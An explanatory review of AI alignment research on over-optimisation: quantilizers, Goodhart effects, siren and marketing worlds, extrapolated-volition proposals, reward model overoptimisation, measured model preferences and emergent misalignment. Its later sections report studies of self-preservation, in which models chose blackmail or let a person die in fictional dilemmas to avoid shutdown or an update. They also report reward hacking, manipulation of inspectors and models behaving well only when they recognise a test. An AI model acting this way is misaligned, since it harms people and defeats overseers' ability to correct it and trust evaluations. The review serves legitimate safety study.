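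Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading goals. In a pinball game, for example, a maximiser learned to earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that learned from recordings of human play did better than the maximisers by the designers' true standard in all three tasks. Compared with imitators that copied all the recordings, a quantilizer that copied only the best 1% did substantially better at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car up a hill.

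### What quantilizers cost

A quantilizer with a base of human actions is unlikely to find plans that people would almost never think of. Suppose only one human plan in a trillion would cure cancer. To choose such a plan reliably, the quantilizer would have to select from the best trillionth of plans, which could make any risk up to a trillion times higher than it is with a human planner. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under a human planner could then become certain.

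In *The murderous shortcut* (2024), Thomas Kwa points out that a quantilizer is not enough if most of the plans that meet a specification are unsafe. If only five plans in a trillion would cure cancer and four of those would kill everyone, a quantilizer that picked one of the five at random would kill everyone 80% of the time, even though almost all of the trillion plans would be harmless.

Repeated use weakens the protection further. If a quantilizer made 10,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. For someone who behaved normally, with a one-in-a-million risk each time, the chance over the same number of choices would be about 1%.

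The increase can be even greater when several choices combine. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions on three successive days, and a person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking each. The chance of all three is one in a billion. A quantilizer that selects from the top 1% each day could make each action 100 times as likely, raising the total risk to one in a thousand. If it instead ranked whole three-day plans and selected once, the risk would be at most one in 10 million, but it would have one round of selection instead of three in which to improve on ordinary behaviour.

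Someone also has to choose the base of ordinary actions and the fraction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the appeal of calling a class of actions safe without trusting every action in it, but questions how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. The choice of base also matters because a system designed to seek merely good results might get them by building a maximiser to do the work. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is highly unusual in its base. The protection would be weaker in a society where people routinely handed difficult tasks to powerful AI systems.

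Developers would also face pressure to select more strictly. In the table, moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% raises the average proxy score from 2.67 to 3.37, while the guarantee falls from 1.67 to −6.63. Developers can see the score but not the hidden cost. A company that stayed at 1% might lose customers to a competitor that selected more strictly, unless an outside limit applied to both.

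### Systems that do not maximise over the whole world

Besides limiting the strength of optimisation, another alternative to an unlimited maximiser is a system without a goal about the whole world. Some people who work on AI safety argue that even a highly capable system could be like this. They are responding to an argument from decision theory. An agent with inconsistent preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Useful agents would avoid this, the argument goes, so they would act as if maximising a utility function, and a utility maximiser would try to take control of everything.

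The last step doesn't follow, because a utility function can give weight to things other than the final state of the world, such as the agent's own actions. For example, a trading system could get 1 point whenever it does what a profit-maximising trader would do, if that action is legal. If that action is illegal, the system gets the point only for making no trade. This system maximises a utility function, but it has no reason to break the law for a larger profit.

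A system can also consider only a narrow range of actions. Chess programs consider only legal moves, so they never try to win by hacking an opponent's computer. Limiting what a goal is about would be less reliable, because a system whose only goal was to keep one house safe might still try to control the surrounding country, and then the planet, to make the house a little safer.

Goals about actions are harder to teach in some ways. A trading firm knows its profit at the end of every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could train an ordinary profit maximiser and then train a second system to imitate only its acceptable actions. This might roughly double the cost, and it would be dangerous if the first system was capable enough to cause a disaster before anyone had built the second.

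Another approach is MONA, a training method that rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of the action, but not for what happens later. A system trained this way has less reason to set up a trick that would work several steps later. The overseer still has to recognise bad actions, which may become difficult if the system understands the situation much better than the overseer does.

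Companies have practical reasons to prefer restricted systems. A customer who gives an agent access to important files does not want it to delete them in pursuit of some larger aim, and a program can write good code without having goals for the rest of the universe. These incentives would weaken if companies thought they were in a race to build superintelligence, or if people began asking AI systems to manage broad areas of life.

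The information theorem does not apply to goals that score actions directly. Marklund and colleagues still see a strong case for scoring outcomes, because designers could then reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it themselves. They also note that developers often train a system for a limited period and then freeze it, so it is not explicitly optimising an objective while people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave for future work whether a frozen system might behave as though it were.

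## Objectives built from human approval or idealised judgement

People could make their own judgement the goal instead of describing what they value. The optimiser would then look for the outcome they would approve of most after examining it. This could help with features that a description omits, since someone looking at a world without friendship may notice that it is missing even if nobody thought to list it. But approval is also a proxy for what people value, and an optimiser that searches enough worlds will find those where the proxy fails.

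### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong imagined an evil superintelligence whose makers have restricted it to proposing future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve a world, its plan goes ahead exactly as described, so the AI can do harm only through its choice of worlds. People judge each proposal by their "inspection criteria", which include their values and every test or clever question they can think of.

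The AI would propose a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. Armstrong described one that might fool him. It seems strange and frightening at first, but the longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand his own values, and whenever he has a doubt, he soon finds something that resolves it. The suffering is in details too complex for a human mind to follow, and a universe has room for far more of these than any inspection can cover.

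The evil AI is in the story only to show that siren worlds are possible. If an AI could design such a world, that world is possible, and a search through all possible worlds will come across it even if nobody wants to deceive the inspectors.

Armstrong accepted that siren worlds might be rarer than wonderful worlds that look just as attractive, because a siren world needs both suffering and a way to conceal it. He was more worried about marketing worlds, which have no horrors to hide but in which everything serves to impress the observer. Suppose two superintelligences compete to show an observer the happiest world. One fills its world with happy people and leaves them alone, while the other uses puppets that can imitate any feeling perfectly. Real people have bad days and rarely announce that they are happy, so the puppets will probably win.

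A world of puppets would be worthless to anyone who thinks value requires experience. But a marketing world could also contain real people who spend an hour a day praising their lives aloud, and little would be lost. Armstrong's argument makes it likely that the top-ranked world is a marketing world, but how bad that world is depends on how much value is sacrificed to make it look good.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

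Armstrong's inspectors are ordinary people with limited time and knowledge. Two earlier proposals would replace their verdict with a better one.

The older proposal, from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

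Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be quicker to prevent things than to promote them. His example was an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

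The main advantage is that nobody has to list human values. Yudkowsky contrasted his proposal with giving an AI ten moral principles. If human psychology contained 245 drives, ten principles would miss 235 even if the AI understood the ten perfectly. His proposal refers the AI to human minds, which would contain all 245. It could also correct moral errors that a whole society shares. If people's extrapolated wishes were for a different system, or for none, the AI would replace itself or shut down.

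The difficulty then lies in the extrapolation. A procedure can be called "extrapolation" without being one, as in Yudkowsky's example of a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. More realistic mistakes are harder to spot. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, says that extrapolation should let people consider more arguments, provided the arguments are not "hacking my brain". Somebody has to define which arguments those are. Some possible arguments would probably persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and if the procedure allows them, the extrapolated person could end up like Armstrong in front of the siren world.

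People's extrapolated wishes might also be unpredictable or contradict each other. In that case, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. This safeguard would not help if the procedure produced a wrong answer with high confidence.

Even a perfect definition of the goal would be useless without a way to make an AI pursue it, which Yudkowsky considered the harder problem. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the proposal only to people extremely confident they can give an AI complicated goals.

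### Indirect normativity

"Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a goal by describing a process that would determine it. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to make such a process mathematically precise. The definition works roughly like this:

1. Collect detailed data about a particular person, such as brain scans.
2. Define a model of the person as the simplest one that fits the data.
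3. Place the model in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power and let it think for as long as it likes.
4. Take whatever the model finally outputs as the AI's utility.

The AI only needs reasonable beliefs about the result of this simulation, which would be far too large to run on any real computer. In the same way, a person can be confident that a chess grandmaster would beat a beginner without working out the moves. Christiano argued that an AI that reasoned as well as people do would know to avoid torturing anyone, because people can already tell that the simulated person would probably object.

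A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal, showed that this knowledge cannot come from the definition alone. Suppose the designers supply a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition would still refer to the same person, but an AI that couldn't break the code would learn nothing about torture from the definition. The AI would also have to observe the world and realise that the definition refers to a human. Christiano hoped that it could do this by watching people or asking them.

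The simulated person could also go wrong. Someone locked up for life to answer one moral question might become resentful and answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power could create a pleasant environment and a community to work with. But a person with control over everything might be tempted to begin by creating some attractive company, and never get round to the question. Small early choices about the environment could also have large effects on the final answer. Christiano noted that people who discovered they existed only hypothetically might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter.

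The AI might also do harm before it knows what its goal requires. Resources are useful for almost any goal, so it might take apart the Earth to build computers to work out the answer. One commenter replied that an AI able to see that it needed those resources could probably also see that it should take them without destroying anything. That reply is plausible if the AI has already recognised that a human will judge the result, but much weaker otherwise.

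Christiano claimed only that his proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution. He later argued in *What is paul-boxing?* that indirect definitions are much less fragile than direct ones. A slightly faulty model of a person makes bad predictions, so observations of the real person quickly rule it out. This is a good answer to the worry that a small error in the model would go unnoticed in ordinary life. It is less reassuring about how the model would behave after a million years of solitary thought, because nobody has observed a person in that situation.

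### Selecting hard on a noisy judgement

Even an excellent judge makes some mistakes. Suppose the judge's score for each option is its true utility plus an error that is independent of that utility. The effect of strong selection then depends on how common extreme errors are, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* noted for proxies in general.

An error is light-tailed if very large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. Human height is light-tailed, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while wealth is heavy-tailed, and some people are a million times as rich as average.

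In the table, true utility follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both kinds of error have a standard deviation of about 1.7, but one follows a bell curve and the other follows Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution.

| Judge's score | Average true utility, bell-curve error | Average true utility, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
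| 2 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

At a score of 4 the two judges are about equally useful. Above that, a higher score from the first judge still indicates a better option, but a higher score from the second is increasingly likely to reflect a huge mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the error is independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and there is no limit to how good an option can be, selecting for higher scores eventually raises true utility above any level. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, average true utility falls back to what it was before any selection.

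Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" for optimisation that achieves nothing, a milder meaning than in the theorems of Cross and colleagues, where human value falls to its lowest possible level. If the options are plans that sensible people might make, the result is an ordinary sensible plan, but if they are all possible arrangements of matter, it is the kind of random universe that Carlsmith considered.

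Keeping a system close to its original behaviour does not solve the problem. Developers measure how far training has moved a language model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They take the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, then average it over the trained model's responses. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, so that an error above a million has a one-in-10<sup>18</sup> chance. If training raises that chance to one in 100,000, the average score increases by 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, because the model behaves as before in 99,999 cases out of 100,000. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024.

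Careful human judgement can have heavy-tailed errors. Bailey (2016) compared 41,000 scientific measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as common as a bell curve would predict. One cause may be that some judgements are much less reliable than others. Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* describes medical trials whose noise varies in this way, so a very high score mostly shows that the trial was unreliable. In one of Neyman's models, treatment quality and the noise in each trial both follow bell curves, but the amount of noise differs widely between trials. The score that gives the best evidence of quality is about 2.8, and it indicates a treatment only 0.57 standard deviations above average. Any higher score indicates a worse treatment.

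### Errors that favour bad options

The assumption that errors are independent of true utility is probably the weakest part of this analysis. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that selecting for high scores never gives a worse result than choosing at random when errors are independent. If errors depend on true utility, selection can do worse than random choice, even if the judge is right on average about every kind of option.

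For example, suppose ordinary plans are worth 0 and the judge scores them with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. One plan in a million is manipulative and worth −10. Half of the manipulative plans fool the judge and score 10. The judge detects the manipulation in the other half and scores them −30, so the average score for manipulative plans is −10, which is their true worth. If an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of 10 million plans, there is about a 99% chance that it picks a manipulative one, even though none of the judge's errors are heavy-tailed.

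A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* made a similar objection. The reviewer said that an expert who normally judges research proposals well might be helpless against one that used superhumanly clever manipulation, and did not expect such failures to behave like random noise.

### Experiments with reward models

Language models provide a small-scale test. Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model to get high rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of the human judge and trained other reward models as proxies for it. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

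For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the formula d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. According to this formula, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour did not measurably improve the gold score it achieved at a given distance.

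Heavy tails are a possible explanation, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 ordinary responses roughly followed a bell curve. They then used an algorithm to search for text with unusually high rewards. The best text it found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They concluded that errors in these models were probably light-tailed, and that the decline Gao's team observed probably came from errors that were not independent of quality, because responses that exploit a reward model may also be worse. They could not search every possible text, so they did not rule out heavy tails.

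*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in training methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted these methods too. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) takes its title from a related problem, in which correcting a single bias redirects the optimisation pressure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

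*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law relating performance to the amount of preference data as well as the amount of optimisation. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and held across different noise levels and optimisation methods.

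These experiments are good evidence that approval learned from limited data stops being a reliable guide under fairly modest optimisation. They are weaker evidence about where unlimited optimisation would lead, because the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement and the formulas describe the range that researchers measured. If the 2022 formula held at every distance, quality would fall without limit, which is impossible on any scale with a lowest score.

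### How much search an inspection can withstand

If people inspect the winning option before it is carried out, and the optimiser offers another when they reject it, their inspection becomes part of the search. The same is true of additional checks. When a world must satisfy an automated test and then a human inspector, an unlimited search finds the worlds that do best at both.

Inspection can still work if the search is small enough, and how small depends on how rare deceptive options are. If one option in a million would fool the inspectors, a random search through a thousand has about a 0.1% chance of including one, while a search through 10 million almost certainly includes several. A second inspection with equally rare and independent mistakes would reduce the proportion that wrongly pass both to one in a trillion. People could then safely search far more options, but no finite number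 of fallible checks would be enough for an unlimited search.

Armstrong pointed out a search can also be too small. He thought a thousand random worlds would probably include no marketing worlds but no good ones either, and that finding a good one might require at least a trillion. One solution is to take the first acceptable world instead of the highest-ranked one. Suppose one world in a billion is good enough to pass and one in a trillion is a marketing world. If people ranked a trillion random worlds, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was a marketing world, and it would probably rank first. If they stopped at the first world that passed, the chance of getting a marketing world would be about 0.1%.

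Another solution is to search only among realistic options, such as the about 33 million possible futures that result from twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about real policies. Armstrong expected this set to contain an acceptable future and probably no marketing world, because the options come from choices that people already have reason to think important. Both solutions depend on his guess that deceptive worlds are much rarer than acceptable ones. They also assume that worlds which merely pass are decent in the respects nobody inspected, which lowering the standard does not ensure.

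The numbers apply only if the options do not come from something trying to win approval. Armstrong stated this condition explicitly for his 33 million futures. If one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval, that single option includes all the searching the AI can do. An optimiser that understands its inspectors well enough can construct a deceptive world directly, however rare such worlds are.

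Inspection is therefore most useful when the result was not selected for its ability to pass inspection. Yudkowsky considered such a check for his own proposal. A "Last Judge" would look at the future that the extrapolation led to and answer only yes or no. He worried that the judge might reject a good future. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be appalled by interracial marriage, and even many abolitionists of the time might have wondered whether ending slavery was worth it if it led to such marriages.

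## Whether AI trained on human data would have values close enough

Developers today train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then adjust it with feedback, examples and written principles until it behaves the way they want. The model may acquire something like human values from this training, even though developers don't give it a formal definition of them. Researchers disagree about how close these learned values are to human ones, and about whether a small difference would matter if the system could remake the world.

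### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares make the pessimists' case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*).

*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that training selects for behaviour, and that many motives can produce the same behaviour. Its example is an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, or instead about bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. Any of these motives would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different worlds if the AI became far more capable and found other ways to get bright colours or approving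 looks.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving children, yet few people today try to have as many as they can. They asked more than 1,500 people online whether they would pay $1 for a million children born next year to each carry one of their chromosomes. Hardly anything else a person could do would spread their genes so widely, but about 49% said no. At a price of $10,000, only 30% said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were not a representative sample and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

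Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for AI training, because developers shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is closer. He would expect humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction to be friendly in the range of situations people now face. If careful breeders kept going, he thinks the method might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution predicts what training will do, but it offers less reassurance about an unlimited optimiser, whose abilities would be far beyond that level.

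An AI with a mixture of motives might have some that resemble human values, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help much. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they reject the idea that an AI that acts kindly 95% of the time must be 95% kind and would therefore leave people a fair share of the universe. An AI might have one drive like curiosity and another like the wish to conserve nature. Once in power, it might explore the universe without being conscious of anything, and preserve a version of humanity edited to its own taste, as people who love nature might still eliminate mosquitoes that kill children.

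They also consider an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe, or about 20 galaxies, to "free people getting what they want". The phrase has many interpretations. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Most people would find a paradise for nematodes worthless or close to it, but a society stuck with the morals of the 2020s could still contain billions of lives worth living. The examples are therefore better evidence that such an AI would waste most of the future's potential than that it would leave nothing of value.

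Yudkowsky and Soares think developers could in principle point an AI at whatever people are trying to do, without writing every human value into it. They think humanity might manage this one day, but they doubt that current training methods are precise enough.

### Concepts that language models already have

Optimists think language models have made it much easier to point an AI at human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had once considered two tasks hard: producing a function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, and making an AI care about that function. Barnett thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, had nearly completed the first task. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, whereas an AI that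 merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, not into its predictions, and he later made a similar point in his note on the Outcome Pump. Another critic said that a program could just as easily phone a random person and ask what was good, and that nobody thought this would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone would be slow and could not follow the AI's reasoning, whereas developers could build a language model into the system.

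If an unlimited optimiser used a language model's answers as its objective, it would be maximising a learned version of human approval. The reward models in Gao's experiments were objectives of this kind, and they became unreliable under fairly modest optimisation. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand judgement better than an ordinary person's. Ordinary judgement is a fair standard for an assistant that fills a cauldron or writes a letter, but an optimiser that can search every possible world needs an objective that never badly overrates a terrible one.

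Another question in the exchange was how much training has to specify. If a model already has a million concepts, one of which is the right idea of human good, singling it out takes only about 20 bits of information, compared with millions of bits in the examples of Marklund and colleagues. But training data can single out a concept only if it includes cases where that concept and similar ones lead to different answers. "What is good for people" and "what a human rater would approve of" lead to the same answer in nearly all ordinary cases, so another million ordinary examples might do very little to distinguish them.

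Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. They also argued that moral judgements appear throughout the text that models learn from, so a model should learn them early, before it is capable enough to be dangerous. On this view, the remaining error would be small and nothing would push it towards the worst outcomes. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reports in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's reply, agreed with the optimists that people have better access to AI systems than to each other's minds, and that evolution is a misleading comparison.

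Another response, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objects that what an AI cares about could stop matching what people want once its situation and abilities change. Scientists' first theories rarely hold up under that kind of change, and after a fatal mistake nobody could retrain the system and try again. Strong optimisation also weakens the claim that nothing biases errors in the AI's values towards bad outcomes, because a search for the highest scores favours worlds that the AI badly overrates.

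### Slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness

As a milder alternative to the paperclip maximiser, Carlsmith considered an AI with slightly odd ideas of what it means to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Developers often use these words to describe the assistant they want. The AI tries to be all three, but he found it unclear how much optimisation it would take for this AI to behave very differently from one with the right ideas.

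For example, suppose one assistant defines helpfulness as doing what the user will be glad of a year later, and another as doing what the user will say they are glad of. Both would repair a spreadsheet when asked, and both might advise selling a bad investment, so ordinary requests would never reveal the difference. But if the second assistant could change the user's brain, which neither definition explicitly rules out, it might get its best result by making the user grateful for everything.

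A rule against altering people's minds would block this plan. An assistant with an almost correct idea of harmlessness might have such a rule and apply it in nearly all the cases a person would. Whether the rule held under unlimited optimisation would depend on what the assistant counted as "altering". The rule might forbid surgery but allow a thousand conversations that had the same effect. The Outcome Pump has the same problem, except that it gets its rules one at a time from a frightened user, while the AI has learned a great many from people. More rules leave fewer gaps, but nobody has shown that they would close every gap.

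Later optimists rely mainly on how models behave. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes current systems as nice and rather naive, like "the world's smartest 12-year-old", and notes that they have stayed that way while developers applied more and more reinforcement learning. If optimising for a proxy reliably produced alien values, one might have expected to see them by now.

Pessimists read the same record differently. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that models are helpful to most people most of the time, but they point to unusual cases, such as chatbots that encouraged users' delusions even though they would call this harmful if asked. They take this as early evidence that knowing what is friendly does not guarantee acting on it. They also mention a less worrying explanation, that a model may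 lose track of what it knows several hours into a conversation. The behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right, so researchers have tried to measure models' values more directly.

### Preferences measured in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, repeating the questions and swapping the order of the options. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ that best explained the choices. In their model, the chance of choosing x over y is

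Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If both outcomes have a spread of 1 and their averages differ by 1, the better one wins about 76% of the time.

More capable models chose more consistently. The largest models showed cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. The measured preferences therefore predict some, but by no means all, of what these models write when they aren't limited to two options.

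Some of the preferences were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, and that the model's own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. If someone asked such a model directly whether it valued some nationalities above others, its answer might be no. Mazeika and colleagues changed preferences like these by retraining a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, even in scenarios the training had not covered.

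An exchange rate between lives, such as GPT-4o's, does not determine what an optimiser would do. Suppose an optimiser can save 1,000 people, in any mix of Japanese people and Americans, and adds up the utility from each group. If its utility is 10 for each Japanese person and 1 for each American, it saves 1,000 Japanese people and no Americans. If its utility is instead the logarithm of 10 times the number of Japanese people plus the logarithm of the number of Americans, it saves 500 of each. Yet if they had to choose one group or the other, both optimisers would value any number of Japanese people as much as ten times as many Americans. Mazeika and colleagues found that logarithmic curves often fitted the models' choices very well, but they did not measure how the models would combine the utilities from different groups, which the optimised world depends on.

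They also measured how steeply models discount the future, by offering $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If a hyperbolic and an exponential curve both halve the value of a reward after ten months, the exponential curve leaves 1.6% of the value after five years and the hyperbolic one leaves 14%. Everything after the fifth year carries less than 2% of the total weight on the exponential curve, whereas the next 35 years together count as much as the first five on the hyperbolic one, and later periods keep adding more. The test offers no evidence that GPT-4o's preferences about money extend to the fate of the universe, but if they did, the distant future would matter to it a great deal.

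Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models strongly disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gained power through coercion, although some capable models were exceptions. Models of all sizes moderately favoured gaining power by other means. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. This last finding fits Yudkowsky's argument that an optimiser would have no reason to correct a flawed goal, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it does not mean current models resist retraining.

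An aversion to coercion is encouraging, but choosing "A" or "B" has no consequences for a model. In a test by Anthropic that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, models made the choice within a story in which they faced an update, and nine of ten acted as though they were willing to let a person die to avoid it. An unlimited optimiser would also not need to seize power from anybody, so an aversion to coercion would protect people only if it also governed how the optimiser used the power it already had.

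As models became more capable, their measured utilities became more alike, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. This similarity is reassuring if the shared values are close to human ones, but it also makes one model less useful for checking another, because both are likely to miss the same problems.

### How training carries over to new situations

Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. After they trained models further on insecure code, the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers produced the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice. A popular explanation is that the training switches the model to an evil persona.

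Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect was more local than this explanation suggests. They trained six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, in 12 combinations. They then asked the models 822 questions from real chatbot conversations, each chosen because it could be answered harmfully. Before the harmful training, they had measured how much each model's internal activity on these questions differed from its activity on the training examples.

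The nearer a question was to the training examples, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect reverse ordering. It was close to zero for the same models before harmful training. The −0.73 figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged answers in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the best layer of the network. Their automated judge also agreed only moderately with human ratings.

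The effect fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. When they prompted models to play an evil character instead of retraining them, harmfulness did not depend on distance.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that the effect was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted where the effect would appear. The paper tested several learning schedules, but none convincingly taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere.

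These results raise problems for both sides. A narrow flaw in training can spread to subjects that no developer thought to check, so its effects may be large. But the spread follows a pattern, and it weakens as situations become less like those in training. If the influence of good training weakens in the same way, which Li and colleagues did not test, it would be weakest in the least familiar situations, and a world rearranged by an unlimited optimiser would be among them.

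Research on good training has so far given mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's post about the work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided it completely.

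*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that training a model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Training carried over better when the model learned to give good advice to users who could themselves reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. In experiments on older Claude models, this cut the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents explaining the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

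The result is evidence that a model can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts, because advising a worried accountant is quite unlike deciding whether to blackmail an engineer. However, the model only generalised from one kind of written dilemma to another.

OpenAI tried a related method at an earlier stage. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, it trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the model's final training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. The two kinds of document made no substantial difference in more realistic tests of conversation and independent work. OpenAI called these early negative results and remained hopeful about other versions of the method.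 The results suggest that later training can erase values a model learned earlier, whether good or bad. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* likewise acknowledges that it did not test whether its improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Good scores and good values

A model may do well on a test because it recognises the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, describes evaluations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, but the model had also become much better at noticing when researchers were testing it. Suppose a model notices 99 out of 100 tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't notice a test. It would misbehave in only 0.2% of tests, but could misbehave in 20% of real use, a hundred times as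 often.

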